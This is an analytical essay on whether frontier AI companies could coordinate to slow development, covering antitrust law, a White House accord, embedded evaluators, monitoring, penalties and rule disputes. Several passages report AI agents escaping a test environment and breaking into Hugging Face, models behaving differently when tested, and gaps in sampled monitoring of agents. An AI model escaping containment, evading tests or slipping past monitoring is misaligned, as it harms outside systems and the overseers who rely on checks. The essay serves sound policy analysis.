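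In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of rival companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They neither promised to slow down nor asked any company to do so.

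Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He had since changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed a three-step plan.

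| Step | Who has to act | Status in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Each company separately | Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI said it would follow |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, partly with government support | Proposal |
| Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments | Proposal |

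Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all of this happened in nine hours. None of the four men named a speed, a starting date or a penalty. The only firm commitment was to admit evaluators, who could help verify a speed limit but would not set one.

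David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the campaign was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate, or an election-season ploy. But refusing would prove little, because a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might also refuse to slow down alone. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a drastic cut by one laboratory reduces risk only about 27% as much as a common rule would.

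### A small group with outsiders

Few companies can afford to develop frontier AI, so cost sets a rough boundary around the group. Axios describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Olson would expect such a small group to bargain more easily, because each member can see what the others do and knows that its own conduct matters. The speed of the replies to Amodei fits this expectation.

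Having few companies is less helpful for keeping an agreement. The companies sell competing products, so they resemble Olson's exclusive group, in which a holdout can take customers from members that show restraint. An American agreement would also not cover Chinese developers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, and cannot recall the copies later. Drawing the group's boundary around today's leading companies would therefore not contain capabilities that others have already released.

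How much damage a holdout does depends on how far behind it is. Suppose the members of an agreement are *L* months ahead of an outsider, and both have been advancing at the same speed. The members then slow to a fraction *r* of that speed while the outsider carries on. It closes 1 − *r* months of the gap every month, so it catches up after

*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

With a lead of six months, the results are as follows.

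| Members' new speed | Time until the outsider catches up | Progress the members have given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the old speed | 24 months | 6 months' worth |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months' worth |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 6 months' worth |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a halt, but either way the total delay equals the original lead. Amodei accepted a limit of this kind when he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. A holdout already level with the leaders pulls ahead immediately, so leaving one of the top American companies out of an agreement would weaken it much more than leaving out a distant follower.

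The calculation is too pessimistic if the outsider relies on copying. Suppose its speed falls to 75% when the members slow to 50%, because it has fewer new ideas to imitate. It then needs 24 months to catch up, and the members can give up 12 months of progress instead of six. The calculation also leaves out the danger from the outsider's own systems, which the members' restraint does not make safer.

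Outsiders can also damage trust among the members. In Schmitt, Swope and Walker's experiment, two outsiders could take as much as they liked, and most of the harm came from members who stopped cooperating in response. Capping what the outsiders could take largely restored cooperation. If AI companies behave similarly, even a modest limit on outside developers could make an agreement among the leading companies much easier to keep. The players could not tell who had broken the agreement, and the effect would probably be smaller if the companies could.

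### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

AI developers that agree to limit what they produce risk an antitrust lawsuit, a risk that villagers who limit grazing on their own pasture usually don't face. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

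Agreements to limit output are a standard example of the second kind. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as one, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The legal risk depends on the pause's design, and Felstead compares several versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models when they are told of the failure. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

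| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts its rivals |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |

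The legally safest form of self-governance also gives a company the least assurance about its rivals. Ostrom's principles include clear rules, monitoring and penalties, but in an antitrust case each of these would help to prove that an agreement existed. Water users in West Basin went to court to make their shared cuts binding, but if AI companies wrote a similar contract, a court might use it as evidence against them.

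AI developers might not be able to defend an agreement in court by arguing that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its damages. If 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month lost a tenth of their subscriptions' value for a year, the damages would be $240 million and the award $720 million.

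Subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the case in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and complained that rivals had replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

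The plaintiffs cited as evidence the public replies of 12 September and the July statement, in which employees had described the pressure not to slow down alone. The case looks difficult to win on the reported facts. Three executives endorsed an essay by a fourth, but the four did not settle how fast anyone would go, so it is hard to say what they agreed to do. The suit may still discourage companies from negotiating those details, because a more precise agreement would give future plaintiffs a stronger case.

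### The search for a lawful route

Amodei had expected this problem. He asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. The two positions are compatible, because a company can admit evaluators without its rivals' agreement but would probably need that agreement to set a common limit on the pace of development.

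Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is broader than a waiver for conversations, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implied that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that requested safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Some of his colleagues had tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

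Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Many favoured guidance instead. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions. One expert suggested a standard-setting organisation. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

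These routes seem well suited to shared tests, incident reports and common safety standards, but less suited to an agreed limit on the pace of development. In a comment to the two agencies, the Mercatus Center said they should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output or suppress innovation. A slowdown deliberately does both for a time. Guidance from federal agencies also would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

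A law that required every frontier developer to stop at specified danger thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also bind holdouts, as the court judgment eventually did in West Basin. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei has since proposed principles for such legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz discusses the proposal in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

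### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics have good reason to ask who would gain from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and preparing to go public. A commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before the June call. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

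Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It might also protect the leader from competition, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader is six months' work ahead of a rival. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell a better product for twice as long. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond a certain capability until safety research catches up, the rival can close the gap while the leader waits.

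In June, Willison (2026) posted a more direct test of the leader's motives, proposed by the programmer Jeremy Howard. Howard said the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else has access to it. He thought this would by definition keep the frontier from advancing. But a rival could use the model to overtake the leader, and the restriction would then pass to the rival. The frontier could keep advancing as companies took turns leading, so the proposal is better at reducing one company's power than at slowing AI down.

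A proposal can be sound even if it serves the people who make it. Ostrom's villagers also made rules that benefited themselves, and the fishers at Alanya gave turns only to boats with licences. A better reason for suspicion is that AI companies could pass the costs of their rules on to customers and smaller competitors who had no part in making them. President Trump raised almost the opposite objection, asking why industry leaders would want regulation that he thought could bankrupt them. Rules could ruin a company or protect it depending on how strict they are, so neither objection can be assessed without knowing what the rules would be.

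### People without a seat

In Ostrom's long-lasting commons, the people who made the rules usually lived with the results. A group of AI companies would make rules for a danger that falls mostly on other people. Stern's version of the participation principle, which gives a role to all interested and affected parties, therefore fits AI better than Ostrom's. Those parties include workers, subscribers and people in countries with no frontier developer.

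Few of them have had any formal part in the proposals. Company employees wrote and signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would give it more time for public debate, which is useful but does not give anyone a vote.

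Members of the public have mostly had to express their views through open letters. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. The signatories did not specify how to measure public buy-in.

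Elected officials offer a more direct connection to the public. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the companies on 3 September to create a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". They wanted third parties to be able to verify it and said that it should not replace government action. But they left the negotiations to the companies, so voters would have had no say in the rules themselves, only some influence over the request for them.

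Wider participation would not automatically slow development, because people affected by AI want different things. The subscribers who sued wanted the full value of their subscriptions, while the signatories of the 2025 letter wanted a ban on the most advanced systems. Some patients may want new treatments as soon as possible. A legislature, unlike a meeting of chief executives, can at least decide between such claims in public.

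An agreement might last even if most people have no say in it. The irrigation system at Alicante lasted for centuries even though most farms were too small to give their owners a vote. But those farmers could see the water reaching their neighbours' fields, while people outside an AI company cannot see what it is training. They would find it much harder to tell when a rule was failing or serving only the people who wrote it.

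### States, Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Ostrom's eighth principle calls for layers of organisation that each handle problems of a suitable size. AI has several layers of rules, but they were not designed to fit together. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but does not limit how fast they may advance. A state can require this disclosure, but it can't negotiate with China or exempt anyone from federal antitrust law.

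The federal government has slowed individual companies while rejecting their requests to slow down together. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Nolan reports that the administration was making such decisions with few rules and little transparency. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes some people in the industry as longing for Biden-style regulation. Delaying a release may not slow development, because a company may still use the model internally to build the next one.

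In September, Trump rejected calls for regulation and promised a task force and an "AI czar". Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, which does not limit the pace of AI development. The federal government had therefore neither set a common pace nor clearly allowed the companies to set one. The conflict between levels of government is sharpest over the framework that state legislators requested. Companies that negotiated it could face a federal antitrust case, or even a suit from the attorney general of a state whose legislators had requested it.

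The European Union's AI Act gives European regulators power over developers outside the EU, because it applies to companies that offer their models there. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is less useful against dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

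European law would also limit the value of an American antitrust exemption, because EU treaties prohibit agreements that restrict production or technical development, although an agreement can qualify for an exception. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top antitrust official has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, while also raising concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A global slowdown agreement might therefore need approval in both the US and the EU.

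How long a slowdown could last depends most on relations with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists Amodei's possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

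Barrett's work on treaties supports this order, since states join more readily when an agreement requires little of them. There are only a few leading AI powers, an advantage climate negotiators never had, and the four countries in the fur seal treaty showed how much a small group can achieve. But those countries could board each other's ships, and each knew it would lose if open hunting resumed. An AI treaty would need a comparable way to check compliance, and both governments would have to believe that racing was worse for them than restraint.

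If Chinese developers slowed to the same speed as American ones, the gap in the earlier example would never close, and the slowdown could last as long as both sides kept to it. But American negotiators have little to offer in return as long as no American rule limits the speed of their own companies.

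## Monitoring and sanctions among AI developers

By the end of 2026, six AI companies had signed a joint pledge, and two of them had agreed to admit outside evaluators. These arrangements make it possible to check whether AI developers meet Ostrom's other four conditions: monitors who answer to the users of the shared resource, penalties that start small and rise, a cheap way to settle disputes, and rules that suit local conditions.

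### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control and audit.

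| Layer | What it has to check |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | What models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems |
| An internal team | Whether those controls work as intended and the company fixes any problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work as intended |
| An independent committee of the board | Reports from all the others, and whether the company fixes any problems |

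The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may advance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

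The accord provides for monitoring, but the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers involves showing the results to rivals, regulators or the public. The outside auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended. For example, a company might intend to review a random one in every thousand actions by its AI agents. An auditor can confirm that it does this, but if an agent takes 100 harmful actions, the reviewers have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

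### A start or a substitute

The best argument for the accord is that so many companies with different views signed it. Anthropic wanted slower development, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented when Amodei called for pacing earlier in September (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). LaCroix and Mohseni's model supports starting with modest rules, because people are more willing to follow a rule that requires little sacrifice. If the companies are in an assurance game, regular meetings and outside audits could give each some confidence in the others.

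But a pledge that everyone can sign may require little beyond what they were already doing. Oil companies had the same problem with drilling standards that almost every operator could meet. The accord improves on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which had no outside checks in the 1990s. Like that programme, however, it sets no targets for results and has no penalties.

A weak agreement can also take the place of a stronger one. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

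The accord deserves little credit for the evaluators who arrived at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, because both companies had announced the evaluations more than two weeks before the signing. A better test of the accord is whether Google, Meta and xAI give outsiders similar access.

### Amodei's November proposals

Two months after signing the accord, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe them in more detail:

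1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers must test these models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer must give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. Companies must wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
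5. The law must limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example by blocking models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. The chemical companies had the same weak-link problem with their most careless member. The proposals fill several gaps in the accord by including a speed limit and a public authority that can stop a company.

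Anthropic also took steps alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that he called Anthropic's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

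These steps can use up much of a company's lead, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead gives up half its lead by waiting six weeks. The steps also weaken Sacks's suggestion that companies calling for a slowdown would never begin one themselves. But a rival can't safely base its own restraint on an experiment that Anthropic may end at any time.

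Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

### Evaluators inside the companies

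Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

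| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee may see | What falls within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| What they may publish | Their conclusions, without a company veto | Their own findings, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |

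Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises the freedom from a veto, which matters because an evaluator who needs permission to publish bad news is of little use to outsiders. METR may also disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

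The monitors Ostrom described were users themselves or answered to the users, who could dismiss them. AI evaluators differ because neither rival companies nor the public can appoint them, dismiss them or decide what they examine.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline an audit.

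The October arrangement addresses part of this criticism. METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, and if Anthropic ended its access, METR could say so publicly. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But METR still has no power to make Anthropic act on its findings, and a team of six is small compared with the roughly 20 people that INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, sent to inspect a single site.

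INPO was strict despite its close ties to the industry, with many of its inspectors working for other utilities. But it answered to the whole industry, and a utility that left it risked losing its insurance. METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI could be the start of something similar, because an evaluator that examines several companies depends less on any one of them. Amodei's third principle would go further by making access a legal duty. He compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but those supervisors work for a public authority, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

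### What METR concluded

METR's reviews in the autumn of 2026 are the best evidence of what this kind of access can achieve. In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, each improvement in capability weakens the reason for confidence in the favourable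 conclusion.

Later that month, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI research was speeding up.

These findings suggest an evaluator willing to challenge a company's claims, and they led to some changes. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in the spring and then prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Evaluators can therefore correct a company's account of itself, at least when the company is willing to accept the correction.

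The public still can't check much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers at least know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

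### What rivals can check

Those redactions show why it is hard for competitors to verify each other's restraint. To show that it is holding back, a company may have to reveal how it trains its models, and a rival could use that information to catch up. Farmers in Valencia could watch their neighbours' gates without learning anything that would help them take more water.

Some activities are easier to check than others.

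| What to verify | What helps | What a company could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, electricity use and the size of data centres | What the chips are doing, or chips rented from someone else |
| Training runs | Records from the computing cluster | A run that it splits up or describes as something else |
| Released models | Tests that anyone can repeat | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
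| Internal models | Tests by evaluators with access | A model that it never shows them |
| New research methods | Conversations with staff and access to their work | An idea that makes training cheaper |

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to see because large data centres need land, electricity and cooling. But the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Suppose a new rule limits a company with 100,000 chips to using a quarter of them for capability research. If it secretly keeps using half and reports the extra 25,000 as serving customers, the data centre looks the same from outside as if it had complied, and uses about as much power. An inspector would need records of what each chip was doing to detect the violation.

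A limit on computing power also becomes looser as research improves. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, a company can obey the limit and still achieve what used to take twice as much computing power. The limit would have to fall to have the same effect, but the company that found the method has a reason not to disclose it.

Model tests avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how the company trained it. Earlier in 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Even a good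 test can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested, and tests before release do not cover what a company does with a model internally.

A trusted evaluator could help by inspecting everything but telling rivals only whether a company stayed within the agreed limit. This would protect trade secrets, such as how the company trained its models, but rivals would have to trust the evaluator completely because they could not check its work. Its independence would therefore matter even more than when it publishes a detailed review.

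### When discovery takes months

The calculation for the repeated fishing game also applies here, with months in place of seasons. Two developers earn 3 a month each if both hold back. One that cheats earns 5 a month until its rival finds out after *k* months, and *L* a month after that. Restraint then holds if

*d*^*k* ≥ 2/(5 − *L*),

where *d* is the weight a developer gives to next month's earnings. With a weight of 0.98, the longest delay that restraint can survive depends on how valuable the cheat's lead remains.

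| Cheat's monthly earnings after discovery | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 months |
| 2 | 20 months |
| 2.8 | 4 months |
| 2.9 | 2 months |
| 3 | None |

Even slow monitoring would be enough if discovery of a violation wiped out the lead it gained, but evaluators would have to discover the violation within a few months if that lead were almost as valuable as continued cooperation.

METR's October reviews described Anthropic and OpenAI as they were in July, a lag of about three months. Its November assessment of research speed appeared only days after the month it covered. None of these checked compliance with an agreed speed limit. An evaluator inside a company may learn of a breach long before publishing anything, but a rival can't respond until somebody tells it.

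If developers agree to advance at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed for three months, it gains the equivalent of a month and a half of full-speed work on the others. This could put a follower in front, since the companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The gain also tends to grow with the delay, so slow detection gives the violator more time to benefit and a larger advantage to keep afterwards. An agreement would therefore work better if evaluators had to report a breach to the other members immediately and complete the full review later.

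A short waiting period can also be harder to monitor than a long one. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and can see only what is happening that day. If a company ignores a 14-day waiting period from start to finish, the inspectors have a 47% chance of visiting during it, but they would be certain to visit during a 60-day period. Permanent evaluators and reliable records would largely remove this difference.

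### Penalties and who could impose them

In the commons Ostrom studied, a first penalty mainly served to show an offender that someone had noticed. The same approach could work for an AI company that files an incident report late. The evaluator could warn the company privately, publicize a second failure, and later require closer monitoring at the company's expense. INPO uses similar steps.

A light penalty is less suitable for a breach that could cause a catastrophe. The men of Shiwa patrolled together every night because one broken dike could ruin other farmers. A government that can block a dangerous training run works more like that patrol than like a system of fines, because it can act before the damage is done.

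A secret speed-up falls between these cases, and its penalty should remove the lead it produced. In the example of a company that cheated for three months, its rivals advance at half speed, so they would need three months to catch up if it stopped completely. A halt as long as the period of cheating would therefore cancel the advantage. A company could still expect to gain from cheating, however, because it might not be caught. A longer halt for each further offence would make the penalty graduated and strengthen the deterrent.

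The European Commission can already fine large developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and restrict their access to the EU market. But the fine may be small compared with the value of a lead over competitors. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a lead raised that valuation by 1%, it would be worth about $14 billion. A 3% fine would reach that amount only for a company with a turnover of about $470 billion.

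The AI Act's fine is much better suited to deterring a company from failing to file a report, which may save it little, than to deterring larger breaches. For those, the threat of losing European customers probably matters more. But neither threat works well against a company that secretly trains a model and keeps it for internal research, which the Act's research exemption may cover.

European penalties also can't replace enforcement elsewhere. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments acknowledged in November that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone.

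Insurers are another possibility, since they gave INPO much of its power, but they would have similar power over AI developers only if the developers needed insurance. Insurers would also base their prices on the claims they expected to pay. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from one that cost the world $1 trillion.

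Customers can punish a careless company by leaving, but only if they know it has been careless. If they move to a developer racing just as fast, the race doesn't slow. Potential employees may have more influence. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

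This is a selective incentive, because only the companies that adopt the practice attract the recruits. Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top". It probably works best for practices that candidates can see and least well for secret breaches. He concedes that it works better for a company in the lead, which gives companies a reason to move faster. The main evidence for the process is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals.

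Chip suppliers have the most direct control over the pace of development. A developer that could not get new chips would eventually fall behind, though its existing chips would keep working. Nvidia signed the accord, but the text contains no provision for it to stop supplying a company that breaks its promises. Nvidia would lose sales by doing so, and an agreement among suppliers to cut off a developer could raise antitrust problems. Governments are better placed to use this penalty. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but his aim is to preserve the lead of democracies, not to punish a breach of a shared rule.

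### Disputes over the rules

Even companies that want to obey a rule can disagree about what it means. Amodei's fourth principle applies the waiting period to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could argue that the period does not apply to its new model because the model is much better at writing code but only slightly better at everything else. Safety research can also make models more capable. If engineers use the new model to find errors in their training software during the wait, one evaluator might call it security work and another capability research.

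Irrigators have the same kind of argument about whether an old man's half-day of digging counts as a day's work. They can settle it easily because everyone saw what he did and many know how much silt there was. Disputes between AI companies would involve confidential evidence, and a decision might be worth billions of dollars to one of them.

The accord provides for regular meetings but does not name anyone who could decide such a case. Companies that tried to settle it among themselves could be accused of using safety rules against a competitor, and antitrust law would make them cautious about talking. Their arrangements with evaluators are only a partial solution. METR can reveal that a redaction affected its findings, which discourages a company from abusing its power, but METR can't appeal to anyone to restore the passage.

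Amodei's proposal comes closer to meeting Ostrom's condition. Under the second principle, the government would need to follow a well-defined process before blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The process would also have to be fast. During a six-month hearing, a company that could go on training would have the advantage even if it eventually lost the case, while one that had to stop could lose its place among the leaders because of a mistaken accusation. A technical panel that could order a short halt within days, with a fuller hearing afterwards, would limit both kinds of damage.

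### Can the rules keep up?

Törbel kept its winter grazing rule for more than 450 years because cows and hay changed slowly, but AI is changing quickly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's data to measure how well base models, which have had only the first stage of training, predict unseen text. It found that their prediction errors had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

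The two figures measure different things, so neither gives the overall speed of AI progress. But even a doubling of that speed would quickly make some rules out of date. If a regulator reviews its safety standards once a year, models that improve twice as fast will make two years of progress at the old rate between reviews.

Voluntary rules can change faster than laws. The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but at the end of November he was still asking Congress for legislation. They agreed quickly partly because the accord left out the difficult matters. Signatories could add stricter standards at regular meetings, but any company could refuse a change it disliked.

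Rules can also adapt to faster development without a new agreement. Amodei's first principle requires a risk assessment each time a company begins training a frontier model, so assessments would become more frequent if companies trained models more often. A fixed waiting period also has a larger effect as development speeds up. If a company takes 120 days to produce each new generation of models, adding a 14-day wait to the cycle reduces the rate at which it produces them by about 10%. If the cycle without the wait shrinks to 60 days, the reduction is 19%. These are upper limits, because the company can use older models to continue its research during the wait.

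Törbel's rule also adapted without a new vote, because each family's limit changed with its supply of hay. Amodei's fifth principle is similar, since it would let capabilities advance only when safety and security had improved to match. However, the villagers could count cows and see how much hay they had, while AI evaluators have no comparably reliable measure of safety. Until they have one, a company and its regulator could look at the same model and disagree about whether the condition had been met.
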